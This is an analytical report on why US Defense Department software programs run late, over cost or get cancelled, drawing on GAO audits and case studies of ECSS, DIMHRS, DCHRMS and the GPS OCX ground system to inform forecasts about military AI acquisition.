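# What decades of failed defense software programs predict about military AI acquisition

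## How the US military buys software, and how often it goes wrong

The US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025, buys a great deal of software. Some of it controls aircraft and satellites, and much of the rest handles office work such as paying soldiers, ordering spare parts and storing medical records. The *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) puts the department's request for information technology and cyber activities in fiscal year 2025 at about $64.1 billion. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, has listed the department's weapons buying as high-risk since 1990 and the modernization of the department's business systems since 1995.

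The Pentagon has begun to buy AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and limited human direction. Most of the department's budget rules, contract types and review habits predate these systems, so its earlier software programs are the obvious basis for a forecast. How reliable that forecast is depends on why those programs failed and why auditors wrote about them rather than others.

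### From a stated need to a working system

Suppose the Army wants a single system to track spare parts across its depots, replacing several old ones that do not share data. Under the traditional process, an office representing the future users first writes a requirements document, which lists what the system must do, how many people will use it, which other systems it must connect to and how well it must perform. For weapons, a joint body in the Pentagon also had to approve the document until November 2025, when the secretary of defense ordered an end to this step.

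The next step is to get funding. The military services assemble their budget requests roughly two years before they can spend the money, so planners in early 2027 are mostly deciding what the services will spend from October 2028. The depot system therefore needs a price and a schedule before anyone has built any of it. If the Army, the Pentagon and Congress approve the request, the effort becomes a program of record, with its own line in the budget and a formal manager.

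The program office then awards a contract, and the type of contract determines who pays if the work costs more than expected. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the vendor's allowable costs plus a fee, so it carries most of the risk of an overrun. Under a fixed-price contract, the vendor promises a defined product for a set sum and absorbs any overrun. Both types are risky for software. Officials tend to choose cost reimbursement when nobody can estimate the work well, and it gives the vendor little reason to resist additions. A fixed price limits what the government pays only while the product stays as the contract described it. When users ask for a change, the government has to negotiate a new price with a vendor that faces no competition. Incentive fees can also fail to work as intended. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the government paid hundreds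 of millions of dollars in fees meant to improve punctuality in the F-35 fighter program, yet the terms let the contractor deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still collect part of the fee.

At milestone reviews during development, a senior official examines the program's documents and results and decides whether it may continue. Operational testing, in which typical users try the system in realistic conditions, comes late. The system also needs an authority to operate, the formal security approval required to run on a government network. For business systems, the responsible official normally allows a limited deployment first, then considers those results and the operational tests before approving full deployment. Sustainment, the long period of upkeep after fielding, takes most of the money. The Pentagon planned to spend $10.9 billion on 24 major business systems in fiscal years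 2023 through 2025, and GAO calculated that 69 percent of it was for running and maintaining them. The average system was 16 years old.

Mistakes made at the start, in the requirements document, do the most damage to software, but they often show only when people use the system. A depot clerk can say in advance that she needs to find a part by its number, but she will learn that the new system rejects her depot's incomplete records only when she tries to load them. If she first uses the system during operational testing, years have passed since somebody wrote the faulty requirement, and the vendor has built a great deal on top of it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, a second report under that title from December 2026, lists difficulty incorporating user feedback among the systemic weaknesses of the Pentagon's traditional requirements policies. GAO found that those weaknesses contributed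 to billions of dollars of spending on capabilities that did not consistently meet troops' needs or timelines.

### Why fixed and growing requirements both sink programs

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) contrasts two ways of developing a system. In linear development, officials define all the requirements at the start, set the cost and schedule early, and judge the work by whether it complies. In iterative development, requirements change as the team shows what works, and managers repeatedly ask whether the results justify more investment. Under the linear method, a vendor can meet every requirement and still deliver a system designed for depots as they were eight years earlier.

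The opposite problem is requirements creep, in which what a system must do grows or changes after officials have set its cost and schedule. Adding a function to half-built software usually means changing what has already been built. The new function may need data that the existing design does not store. The redesign then disrupts connections to other systems, and testers have to repeat work they had finished. The budget request, written two years earlier, does not include money for this extra work.

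Though these faults seem opposite, both result from the long wait before anyone uses the product. The longer the wait, the more outdated the original requirements become, and the stronger the case for changing them. If managers refuse the changes, the system arrives obsolete. If they accept them, delivery slips and more of the requirements go out of date in the meantime. Iterative teams change their requirements constantly, but they do so after delivering a minimum viable product, the smallest version that users find useful. A late change then delays the next addition, while users keep what they already have.

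The depot system would probably be an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which is commercial software that runs an organization's logistics, pay or finance on one shared database. ERP software comes with standard procedures built in. The buyer can adopt them, which means changing how thousands of people work, or pay to alter the software. Under Pentagon policy, officials are supposed to keep customization to a minimum, but they have not always done so. Officials of one program, Maintenance Repair and Overhaul, told GAO that its cost had risen by $815.5 million since January 2023. They attributed the increase to extra customization, newly identified requirements and a surge of work to protect the schedule, which still slipped by 15 months.

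### What counts as failure

A software program fails if the Pentagon cancels it before anyone has used it, if users receive it and find it unfit for their work, or if it runs far over its cost and schedule. Cancelling a poor idea after a few months and a small sum is good management. Cancelling a program after years of heavy spending is a more serious failure, as when the Pentagon ended the Space Force's new ground control system for GPS satellites in April 2026, after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion.

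Overruns need the most careful interpretation, because they are strong evidence of failure only when the buyer paid more for the same thing or for less. The Defense Agencies Initiative, a financial management system, reported a cost increase of $333 million and a delay of 48 months, the longest in the 2025 assessment. The growth came from added program support and from extending the system to more organizations, which is partly a sign of demand. GAO has also called the system a key reason the Marine Corps achieved a clean audit opinion in fiscal year 2025, its third in a row, while the Pentagon as a whole remained the only federal agency without one. GAO cautions that higher costs or longer schedules do not necessarily indicate mismanagement when superiors have directed a program to take on additional work.

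### GAO's "fail slow" argument

Auditors have criticized the Pentagon's early commitments and long schedules for decades, but the Pentagon has kept making them. In a June 2026 report for a House subcommittee concerned with waste, GAO argued that this happens because the Pentagon structures its programs to "fail slow" and the people involved are mostly responding to their incentives.

The argument begins with the budget, because planners must secure long-range funding before anyone fully understands a program's business case, by which GAO means the balance of technology, design knowledge, money and time needed to turn a need into a product. Officials then have reason to commit the money quickly, because idle funds may go to another program. The safe choice is to award a very large development contract early, which officials often also justify as a way to preserve the industrial base. Success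 comes to mean "activity (money spent), not … outcomes (capability delivered)". Early milestone reviews do little to correct this, because officials approve programs based on paperwork, promises and optimistic assumptions, without a working product to examine. When the assumptions prove wrong, managers cut the number of units, drop promised features or accept a deficient system years late. By then, so much money has been spent that the program is hard to stop.

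The Navy exercised contract options worth over $3.4 billion for six Constellation frigates before it had completed the basic and functional design, and in November 2025 it announced the end of work on four of them. The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System, an augmented-reality headset for close combat, is closer to software. GAO lists its estimated cost at $1.8 billion, and after three acquisition efforts since 2018 it has yet to deliver an operational capability. The program produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which fell short of what soldiers needed. The Army will store these units, apart from some it may use for testing, and plans to start again with a new prototyping program.

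Delays also cause further delays. While a new system is late, the military pays to keep the old one running, which leaves less money to fix the problems that delayed the new one.

GAO bases its remedy on commercial product development. The companies it studied reassess the business case for each product at least every six months, and they hold back the largest sums until they have validated a design for a minimum viable product. These practices let them drop bad ideas early, before spending much money on them.

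This account of the incentives is persuasive, and it explains why capable officials keep repeating a known mistake, which incompetence alone would not. The case for the remedy is weaker. GAO picked the 14 companies in its 2023 study of iterative development partly for their rankings, awards and financial success, so it compared the Pentagon's ordinary practice with that of successful firms and would have left out any that worked iteratively and failed. A company can also drop a product line, whereas the Space Force has to keep controlling GPS satellites even if the replacement software is in trouble. The Pentagon has implemented almost none of GAO's recommendations on iterative development from 2022 to 2024, so the full remedy is untested there.

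Some evidence does come from inside the department, which has a fast track for weapons called the middle tier of acquisition. Programs on this track should produce something within five years. GAO found in its annual assessment that 18 of 40 programs entered the track with immature technologies from 2018 through 2025, and many have struggled to mature them in time. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years. That fits the argument that the department should wait for knowledge before committing, though the F-15EX was a fairly easy test because it is an updated version of an aircraft that had been in production for decades.

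### How often programs run late or over cost

The nearest thing to a failure rate comes from GAO's two annual series, one on weapons and one on business systems. The July 2026 weapons assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs, with planned spending of more than $2.4 trillion. Its best-known figure is that major programs are now expected to take an average of just over 12 years from start to first usable capability. That is total development time, but an Army Times (2026) headline wrongly described the programs as 12 years behind schedule.

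The average combines actual and forecast times. The 43 major programs that have already reached a first capability took about 132 months (11 years), and another 17 that have not expect to take 149 months. The average excludes six more that have yet to set a new date, most of them because of extensive delays. GAO expects the average to rise further, partly because several programs have postponed tests and production decisions without moving the delivery dates that depend on them.

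Of the 72 major programs for which GAO had cost data, 46 reported increases totaling $122 billion, 16 reported decreases totaling $47 billion, and ten reported no change. A rise or fall in cost does not by itself show whether a program failed or succeeded. Part of the portfolio's cost growth came from a decision to buy more Ford-class aircraft carriers. A cancellation can also appear as a saving, as when the Army terminated its M-10 Booker combat vehicle and the program's estimated cost fell by 62 percent, a figure that omits about $65 million in termination costs. The reported cost of a Navy communications aircraft fell because of a change in the inflation calculation.

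The business series is smaller but more relevant here, because its programs consist mainly of software. For the June 2025 edition, GAO asked the offices running 24 major programs how their costs and schedules had changed since January 2023. Twelve reported cost increases, from $6.1 million to $815.5 million, with a median of $173.5 million. Seven reported delays of 3 to 48 months, with a median of 15. Ten reported no change in either cost or schedule. One of the two programs whose costs fell had lost $340 million of its funding to other Navy priorities and was three months late.

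The 2025 assessment also has limited data on how well the systems work, which budget results don't measure. Nineteen of the programs had systems in operation and reported performance against targets. One met all of its targets, 17 met at least one but not all, and one met none. Programs set these targets themselves, and five of the 19 did not report measures in every required category, so it is hard to tell whether these results are good or bad.

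The previous year's edition, which GAO published in July 2024, reported similar problems. Thirteen of 21 business programs had cost increases since January 2022, with a median increase of $163.3 million, and seven had delays of 15 to 36 months. The two editions cover overlapping periods and many of the same programs, so the 2024 edition only modestly confirms the later one. GAO has since reviewed 18 business systems with $10.3 billion in planned spending for fiscal years 2024 through 2026. Its September 2026 summary, *Fraud Risks in Defense IT Systems Are Costing Taxpayers Billions*, deals with fraud and contains no newer figures for cost growth or delay.

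### What the record can and cannot predict

Auditors select mostly large programs, so these results don't show that the next AI purchase has about an even chance of going over budget. A weapons program generally enters the annual assessment if it will cost more than $1 billion to develop or more than $4.5 billion to procure, in 2024 dollars. A business system counts as major if its budget exceeds $250 million over the Pentagon's five-year plan. The 24 business programs in the 2025 assessment accounted for about $4.2 billion of the fiscal 2025 request, roughly 9 percent of the $47.8 billion the Pentagon sought for unclassified information technology. Neither group includes classified programs. A small purchase of commercial software, or an AI pilot costing a few million dollars, would not normally appear in either. If large projects fail more often than small ones, as seems likely, the published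 rates overstate the risk for most of what the Pentagon buys.

The detailed histories have a stronger bias. Congress investigates programs because they collapsed, so those that finish on time rarely get a long inquiry. Investigators can show that a cancelled program had vague requirements, a weak manager and an optimistic schedule, but without equally close studies of successful programs, they can't show that those lacked the same problems. The clearest example is fixing requirements early, which was standard practice across the major weapons programs, including many of the 43 that reached a first capability. It may therefore explain why nearly all programs are slow better than it explains why some fail and others survive.

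Program offices also supplied many of the reasons GAO reports for cost growth, by answering a questionnaire. Officials may find it easier to cite new outside requirements than their own bad estimates. The record could also improve only because fewer testers will find fewer faults, and a later auditor could mistake that for progress. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports GAO's finding that workforce cuts have left weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

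The main limitation for studying software is that the weapons figures combine it with everything else. A warship can be late because of its shipyard as well as its code, and some weapons programs do not report software spending separately, so nobody can isolate software's share of the 12-year average. The business figures avoid that problem, but they cover ledgers, personnel records and warehouse systems, whose correct output can usually be specified in advance. That is harder to do for an AI agent, so averages from either set are poor guides to what will go wrong with one. Histories of individual software programs are biased toward disasters, but they at least show the order in which decisions were made and what each one cost.

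## Two cancelled business systems: ECSS and DIMHRS

The Air Force began planning the Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS) in 2004 as a single ERP system for all of its logistics. It cancelled the program in November 2012, after spending $1.03 billion. The Defense Integrated Military Human Resources System (DIMHRS) was meant to handle pay and personnel records for every service. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2010, after spending 12 years and about $1 billion on it. Both programs started from commercial software that other organizations were already using, so neither depended on new technology. The difficulty was in adapting the software to the military's practices, or changing those practices to fit the software.

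### How the Air Force spent $1 billion on ECSS

*Root Cause Analysis of the Expeditionary Combat Support System Program* (Bliss, 2013) is the most detailed public account of ECSS. Gary Bliss directed the Pentagon office that investigates why programs go wrong, and he was answering two senators who wanted to know why ECSS had failed and why it had taken so long to cancel.

The Air Force promoted ECSS as a system that would replace "more than 420 aging systems" and serve over 250,000 users. Its own reviewers later estimated that, measured by connections to other software, ECSS was 28 times larger than any other ERP system, finished or in development. Accounts differ on how many systems it was supposed to replace. *How the Air Force's ECSS went wrong* (Perera, 2013) gives a figure of at least 240 and reports the reviewers' finding that the Air Force never had a clear picture of the number.

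In October 2005 Oracle beat SAP to win an $88.5 million contract for the software. Officials understood that the three Oracle products in the bid already worked together, or easily could, but almost immediately learned otherwise. They discussed ending the contract and holding a new competition, but decided to continue. The Air Force then hired Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) as system integrator, the contractor that adapts purchased software to the buyer's organization. Two unsuccessful bid protests delayed the start until March 2007.

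For the next two years CSC led the work of defining requirements, and the government could see little of it. The Pentagon restructured the program in September 2009, dividing it into four increments instead of three and telling the Air Force to work only on the first. The Air Force's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*, a budget document, describes the new plan as four releases with six pilots, instead of three with none, and states that the plan preserved all of the intended functions. A second restructuring, begun in October 2010, split the first increment into four pilots and introduced detailed measures of progress. By September 2011 officials could tell from those measures that the program was still missing its targets.

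The Air Force terminated CSC's contract in March 2012. When it cancelled ECSS that November, its spokesman said the program had produced no significant military capability. According to TechCentral.ie's *USAF scraps ERP project racking up $1bn in costs*, he added that another $1.1 billion would buy about a quarter of the original scope, which the Air Force could not field until 2020.

This history complicates the case for iterative development. Pentagon policy in 2004 favored spiral development, in which a program could begin without final requirements and work them out from users' feedback. Bliss considered this ambiguity a principal cause of the failure. But users can only give feedback on software they have, and the Air Force's original plan for ECSS left requirements open without including any pilots to settle them. Once the program had small pilots and proper measurements, officials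 needed about a year to find out that it was failing, by which time six years had passed since the first contract.

### Business process reengineering

Business process reengineering means changing an organization's procedures to fit those built into an ERP package. Bliss argued that an ERP buyer is paying mainly for this work and only secondarily for the software.

Staff first map the existing, or "as-is", process, recording who does each step, what data they use and which rule requires it. They then separate the useful steps from those that survive out of habit or because an old computer system needed them. They design the "to-be" process from the useful steps, keeping it as close as they can to the procedure in the software package. Somebody with enough authority has to rewrite the regulations and job descriptions that conflict with the new process. The integrator can then configure the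 software, load corrected data and train the users. The old process has to keep running meanwhile, which is one way ERP projects differ from weapons purchases. The Air Force can retire an old aircraft when it brings in a new one, but it has to keep supplying parts while it reorganizes supply.

In a hypothetical example, a mechanic needs a hydraulic pump. In the commercial package, he enters a part number, the software checks the stock and reserves a pump, and a supervisor approves the request if the price exceeds a set limit. Under his base's old procedure, a clerk also gives the request a number in a local format, a second officer approves any part for certain aircraft, and a file goes overnight to a separate maintenance system.

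If the Air Force keeps the old procedure, programmers must add a field for the local number, write a second approval route that recognizes the relevant aircraft, and build a connection to the maintenance system. The officer will probably also want the printed report he has always had. None of this code comes with the product, so the government has to retest all of it, and may have to rewrite some, whenever the vendor issues a new version. Dropping the second approval would require no code, but a senior official would have to change the regulation and tell the officer that his signature is no longer required. An official would still have to make that decision if an AI tool translated the old code, because a faithful translation would keep the second approval.

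The original strategy for ECSS was to buy commercial software and alter it as little as possible. Air Force leaders endorsed that strategy in briefings and articles, so Bliss found its collapse "perplexing". He explained that without a map of the old and new processes, nobody had grounds to refuse a request for changes. Air Force logistics experts listed the reports, connections and extra functions they wanted, the integrator's experts responded to the list, and agreeing was easier than arguing.

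The contract made matters worse. The Pentagon had required a firm fixed price, but ECSS needed so many changes, each negotiated separately, that CSC in effect recovered all of its costs. The government still didn't get the cost information that a cost-reimbursement contract normally provides. The program was supposed to use earned value management, which compares the budgeted cost of completed work with its actual cost. In ECSS the two figures were identical in every period, so managers could learn nothing from them. The program office eventually concluded that the method was ineffective on a fixed-price contract and dropped it.

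### Three official explanations

Bliss tried to separate the causes that could each have made the program fail from the problems that followed from them. The main cause, in his view, was that the Air Force did not understand its existing processes or define the new ones. He considered letting CSC lead the requirements work the earliest and most damaging management error. He treated the optimistic cost estimate and the unsuitable contract as consequences or lesser problems. He also declined to blame requirements creep, although a financial module taken on from another system and the rising cost of a second set of functions together accounted for $270 million of estimated cost growth.

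The Air Force's own review team similarly found that the service had tried to map its current systems, design the future ones and build the software all at once, when it needed to understand the data first. The team also reported that developers worked in an environment unlike the one where the system would operate, and that staff feared for their jobs. The program had six managers in eight years and five program executive officers, the officials above the managers, in six years. Dayton Daily News' *Air Force report finds faults in $1B program cancellation* adds that the program went through ten organizational arrangements.

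The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put more weight on culture and accountability in its 2014 investigation, described in *Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations Releases Report on ECSS Program*. It blamed strong resistance to change in the Pentagon and argued that turnover among managers had left nobody answerable for the result. It wanted program executives to stay in their jobs until key decisions were complete, and someone else to check that program offices had done their reengineering, which the offices had been certifying themselves.

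All three accounts report that the Air Force did not know what it was replacing. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because Bliss drew on the Air Force team's work and the subcommittee relied partly on the Air Force's admissions. Still, the Air Force had little reason to admit to a failing it didn't have.

The Navy's experience favors Bliss's explanation over the subcommittee's. The Navy put an ERP system into use across its organization in the same years, under the same Pentagon rules and presumably with much the same attachment to old habits. If resistance to change were enough to make a program fail, the Navy's should have failed too. Bliss credited three earlier pilot projects, from which the Navy developed a way of doing business "that it could live with". The comparison doesn't isolate a single cause, since Bliss noted that the two programs differed in almost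 every respect he had criticized. Turnover probably hurt ECSS by weakening its process maps, because a manager who leaves after 16 months takes along whatever he has learned about how the depots work.

The Air Force team also defended the program, and here its account is the least convincing of the three. The reviewers concluded that ECSS "wasn't the failure people think it was" because they thought much of the work could be reused, though they would not say what percentage. CSC, which had an interest in that conclusion, agreed. The claim is believable for the inventories of old systems and data, which any later effort would need. There is little sign that it holds for the software. The Air Force fell back on its existing logistics systems, and about a year after the cancellation it was only beginning to assess what they needed after what its spokesman called "years of decay". Outsiders cannot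 check much further because, according to Federal Times' *Report details factors behind flameout on $1B Air Force logistics project* (2013), the Pentagon released only a summary of the review and refused to release its answers to the senators even after the committee's chairman asked.

### Why cancellation took so long

Bliss found that officials seriously considered ending ECSS three times, in 2009, 2010 and 2012. He thought their reasons for not ending it sooner were hard to reconstruct, but he named excessive optimism, a preference for the status quo and reluctance to abandon money already spent.

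The figures that decision-makers saw also made it easier to continue ECSS. Supporters kept citing the $12.3 billion in benefits that the Air Force had projected for the whole program. By then, the Pentagon had authorized work on only the first of four increments, which had expected benefits of $677 million, about 5 percent of the total. The latest cost estimate covered only that increment, so officials were weighing the cost of one increment against the benefits of all four, with no current estimate of what the other three would cost.

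A deadline set by Congress also helped keep the program going. The Pentagon had to have auditable accounts by 2017, and several Air Force leaders said that the hope of using ECSS to meet this requirement contributed to the decision to continue in 2010. Two years later, a major reason for cancelling ECSS was that it would miss the deadline.

Bliss defended some of the delay, arguing that officials needed solid evidence before ending a program of this size. That is a fair defense of the months after October 2010, when the program was finally collecting useful measurements. It does not justify the delay from 2007 to 2009, when the lack of measurements was itself a management failure, or the 14 months between September 2011 and the Air Force's recommendation to cancel. Bliss's office was also part of the organization whose head had overseen ECSS and approved its restructurings.

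While ECSS was still running, Ketrick, Bailey and colleagues (2011) wrote *Assessment of DoD Enterprise Resource Planning Business Systems* for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that works for the Pentagon. They found that a manager who recommended pausing or cancelling a program still had to meet its cost and schedule targets or lose its funding. They advised the Pentagon to curtail deployment of any service's ERP system that did not yet have a significant body of users until it had reviewed what problem the system was meant to solve.

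### DIMHRS and the problem of joint requirements

Unlike ECSS, which failed within a single service, DIMHRS had to satisfy all of them. It grew out of the 1991 Gulf War, when Army Reserve and National Guard troops received late or inaccurate pay, partly because the military's many pay and personnel systems did not share data. In 1996 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended one joint system built on commercial software, and the Pentagon started the program in February 1998. According to a case study from the University of Washington Information School, the program was meant to combine the records of 3.1 million service members using the commercial package PeopleSoft, with Northrop Grumman as prime contractor. At its peak it employed 600 people to combine up to 90 systems.

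In February 2005, when DIMHRS had an approved design but no users, GAO's *DOD Systems Modernization* (2005) estimated from a random sample that 77 percent of the system's detailed requirements were difficult to understand (range 60 to 89 percent). Many did not explain how a business rule related to the laws and data it depended on, or where the figures for a calculation would come from. This is a serious gap in a pay system, because a programmer who does not know which record holds a sergeant's years of service cannot write the code to calculate her pay.

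The services had accepted the general requirements but never formally accepted the detailed ones. Program officials told GAO that getting some users to agree to them would be impractical and would delay the program, because those users were reluctant to accept joint rules that meant major changes to their work. To protect the schedule, the officials went ahead without their agreement. Army leaders were committed to the system, but Navy and Marine Corps leaders doubted that it would be better than what they had.

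Only the secretary of defense and his deputy could settle these disputes, because only they had authority over everyone involved. One office was responsible for the requirements and another for buying the system, while 11 organizations, reporting through five chains of command, had to prepare to use it. Formal reviews did little to make up for this divided authority. In April 2003 the Pentagon's comptroller certified that DIMHRS was consistent with the department's master plan for business systems, although neither the system nor the plan existed yet. The comptroller relied on the program manager's promise that the system would match the plan.

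GAO made these criticisms five years before the cancellation, which makes them stronger evidence than anything in the inquiries into ECSS, because investigators who know that a program failed can always find faults to blame. At least one of the faults GAO identified led to a specific breakdown. GAO had warned that the program had not finished defining the interfaces between DIMHRS and existing systems. The government began acceptance testing in August 2008 but could not complete it. The Department of Defense's *Defense Integrated Military Human Resources System (DIMHRS)*, a summary by the Pentagon's testing office, lists deficiencies with interfaces, data conversion and system performance as the reasons. GAO has issued similar warnings about programs that survived, so an unfavorable audit is a sign of risk but doesn't prove that a program will fail.

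The Army was supposed to start using DIMHRS in April 2006. The program cancelled that date and four later ones, according to the Eastern New Mexico News (2010). In 2008 the Army still had no reliable way to learn how the product would differ from what it had asked for. A second GAO report titled *DOD Systems Modernization* warned that the Army might therefore be unprepared to deploy the system on schedule.

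After an independent review, the deputy secretary of defense ordered the program to finish a common core of software and told each service to build its own pay and personnel system on it. When the Pentagon ended the joint effort, Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the program had been "a disaster". Defense Secretary Robert Gates said this cut had caused no controversy in the department, unlike many of his others.

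### Whether separate systems did better

Ketrick and colleagues had recommended building each system at the level where one accountable leader controls the whole process. For military pay and personnel, that suggests a separate system for each service. The services' separate successors to DIMHRS are therefore a rough test of whether a smaller scope helps.

The Army went furthest, bringing its Integrated Personnel and Pay System (IPPS-A) into use across its active, Guard and Reserve forces in January 2023. This gave one service part of what DIMHRS had promised to all of them. IPPS-A is based on PeopleSoft, as DIMHRS was, which suggests that the choice of product did not stop the joint program. But the Army launched the personnel functions first and kept calculating pay on its older systems, which it planned to replace at a later stage. Pay errors were the original reason for DIMHRS, and 13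 years after its cancellation the Army had still not replaced the software that calculates pay.

The Air Force and Navy efforts, by contrast, were stopped as they neared completion. The Air Force Integrated Personnel and Pay System (AFIPPS) used Oracle software, with Accenture as the contractor. An April 2025 status update described it as on track for a first deployment that June and projected savings of $39 million a year. On May 30 a senior Air Force official halted it by memo, after the service had spent $368 million. Pentagon leaders also dropped the Navy's equivalent, Navy Personnel and Pay (NP2). These details come from HR Grapevine (2025), which relayed a Reuters investigation. Fudzilla's *Pentagon torches $800m in working HR projects* (2025), which drew on the same investigation, valued the projects at more than $800 million combined and named Salesforce, Palantir and Workday as the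 vendors in line to replace them.

Neither case is clear evidence for or against a smaller scope. According to these accounts, officials stopped both systems for reasons other than a failed test, and both had come closer to deployment than DIMHRS ever did. But status updates come from the programs themselves, and ECSS had encouraging ones too. Late in that program, the director of the Air Force's Logistics Transformation Office told reporters he expected it to continue in a "restructured and refocused" form. Nobody knows whether a personnel system's data and interfaces work until clerks use it to process real transfers and promotions.

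By September 2026, the Navy had moved the personnel records at its data center in Millington, Tennessee, to a secure cloud (Quinn, 2026, *Navy Completes Millington Data Center Cloud Move*). The move may make the records cheaper and safer to store, but it does not connect them to pay records.

Narrowing the scope to one service seems to have removed the worst problem of DIMHRS, the need for rival services to agree on one set of rules, but the work was still slow. A program that takes six years to reach its first users also has to survive every change of leadership in that time. AFIPPS, which began in 2019, did not survive those changes.

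### The civilian system cancelled in 2025

The Defense Civilian Human Resources Management System (DCHRMS) covered the Pentagon's civilian employees and used Oracle's cloud software. It began in 2018 and was planned to cost $36 million and take one year to develop. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended it on March 20, 2025, when it was $280 million, or 780 percent, over budget. According to the official announcement, *DOD to cut $580 million in spending* (Olay, 2025), he said it was nearly eight years behind schedule, which is impossible for a program that was seven years old. MeriTalk reported a delay of six years, which fits the dates.

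On the surface, DCHRMS repeats the pattern of ECSS and DIMHRS. The Pentagon bought a commercial product on an optimistic estimate, spent several times the planned amount and cancelled the program late. Hegseth conceded in his memo that replacing the old personnel software was "an important mission we still need to achieve", according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle, Leidos Contract Targeted by US Pentagon Cost-Cutters* (2025).

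The causes are much less certain. Nobody has published an inquiry into DCHRMS comparable to those on the earlier programs, and the figures come from officials who were presenting the cancellation as a saving. The 780 percent overrun may reflect heavy customization or, equally, a first estimate that was never realistic, since a year and $36 million is very little for replacing a large part of the department's civilian personnel software.

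The work has now moved to a larger program. In December 2025, *Creating "Federal HR 2.0" by Consolidating Core Human Capital Management* (Vought and Kupor, 2025) announced a single personnel system for the whole federal government. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) plans to replace more than 100 systems with one platform for 2 million employees, according to *OPM's long-planned HR overhaul moves ahead with $396M award to Oracle* (Wakeman, 2026). MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon is in the second group of agencies, which are due to move in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

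The Federation of American Scientists' *A pre-mortem on OPM's HR 2.0 initiative* treats DCHRMS as a failure that HR 2.0 should learn from. HR 2.0 resembles DIMHRS even more closely, because many organizations with their own personnel rules must again accept one set of procedures. But its sponsors, Russell Vought, who runs the White House budget office, and Scott Kupor, who runs OPM, together have influence over agencies' money and personnel rules, while the managers of DIMHRS controlled neither. The amount of custom code the Pentagon requests when its turn comes will be an early sign of whether that influence is enough.

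## The GPS ground control system cancelled in 2026

ECSS and DIMHRS failed largely because the military had not settled how its own offices should work. The Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX) had a much clearer job. Ground controllers track the orbit of every GPS satellite, measure the drift of its clocks and send up corrections. OCX was supposed to replace the system they used, the Architecture Evolution Plan (AEP), which the Air Force had fielded in 2007. AEP lacked modern protection against cyberattack and could not use the best features of newer satellites. The most important is M-code, a stronger, encrypted military signal that is harder to jam or imitate.

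The Air Force gave Raytheon, now part of RTX, the development contract in February 2010 and expected delivery by early 2016. The Space Force, which later took over GPS, accepted the software in July 2025. The Pentagon cancelled the ground control system nine months later, on April 17, 2026.

### Why the cost figures differ

The U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026) puts the cost of OCX up to January 2026 at about $6.27 billion, including all of Raytheon's funding to that date and the government's own testing and support. GAO gives a figure of more than $7 billion. Most of the gap is probably inflation, because GAO's annual assessment restates costs in fiscal 2025 dollars, which raises the value of money spent in the early 2010s. GAO's figures for OCX's software imply an estimated total of about $7.7 billion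 for the whole program, of which the Pentagon had spent over 90 percent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels $6B GPS Ground System Contract* describes the $6.27 billion as the projected cost of finishing OCX, but the Space Force gave it as the cost to date.

Sources also differ on the original estimate. Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing 'insurmountable' challenges* gives $3.7 billion, while Via Satellite gives $3.9 billion. GAO's *Global Positioning System* (2019) offers a more consistent comparison, showing that costs had grown by about 68 percent, or at least $2.5 billion, since 2012. Officials therefore knew about most of the overrun seven years before they cancelled the program.

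### A contract ahead of the design

The early history comes mainly from GAO's *GPS* (2015). From 2007 the Air Force paid Northrop Grumman and Raytheon about $160 million each to build competing prototypes. It then awarded Raytheon an $886 million contract before the review that formally authorizes development, and before either company had completed a preliminary design. Officials believed the prototypes had reduced the risk, and they wanted to stop paying two companies. They also wanted to catch up with the new GPS III satellites, whose development contract was already 21 months old.

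The preliminary design review took place in August 2011, after the Air Force had spent more than $1 billion on the program. The reviewers could examine only part of the design. Raytheon had completed two of the software's eight iterations, and for the other six it had only allocated requirements at a high level. When work proved difficult, Raytheon deferred it to a later iteration. The Air Force could not run GPS on any of the iterations until nearly all of them were finished, so the program lacked the main benefit of iterative development.

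Raytheon officials estimated that nearly two-thirds of the requirements in place at the 2011 review had changed by mid-2012. The company had an interest in blaming changed requirements, but the Air Force did revise the specifications for OCX's connections to other government systems and for M-code, which existed only in preliminary form when Raytheon won the contract.

The satellites' schedule disrupted the program further. In January 2012 the Air Force changed the contract so that Raytheon would first deliver Block 0, a subset of the software for launching and testing GPS III satellites. Raytheon therefore had to rework its development plan two years into the job. The Air Force had expected to launch the first of those satellites in May 2014 but did not launch it until December 2018.

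### Security rules that Raytheon expected the Air Force to waive

From the start, OCX had to comply with a Pentagon directive on information assurance, an older term for cybersecurity. Earlier programs had routinely obtained waivers from some of the directive's rules, and Raytheon began work expecting that OCX would too. The Air Force granted none because of the growing cyber threat and the importance of GPS to soldiers and civilians. Raytheon officials told GAO that the company did not understand how much work compliance would take until as late as 2013.

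Much of this growth therefore came from enforcing a rule that already existed. The rest came from changing threats, which led the Air Force and Raytheon to revise their view of what compliance required. Security is expensive to add late because it affects many parts of a system, including how operators log in, how components exchange messages and which outside code programmers may use. The Air Force found in 2012 that Raytheon had included open-source software without making sure it met the rules. Raytheon answered that the contract did not specify how far it had to scan such code, but its programmers still had to redo a significant amount of work.

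In May 2015 the Pentagon set five "tripwire" milestones for cost and schedule. A month later, Raytheon forecast that it would breach four of them. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2016) attributes the breaches to the late discovery of security deficiencies, urgent tasks competing for resources, and the code needed to correct 635 gaps in systems engineering, which divides a system's functions among its parts and specifies how the parts connect. The software grew by about 40 percent. Security cannot explain all of this growth, since many of the engineering gaps would presumably have needed correcting even if the Air Force had waived every security rule.

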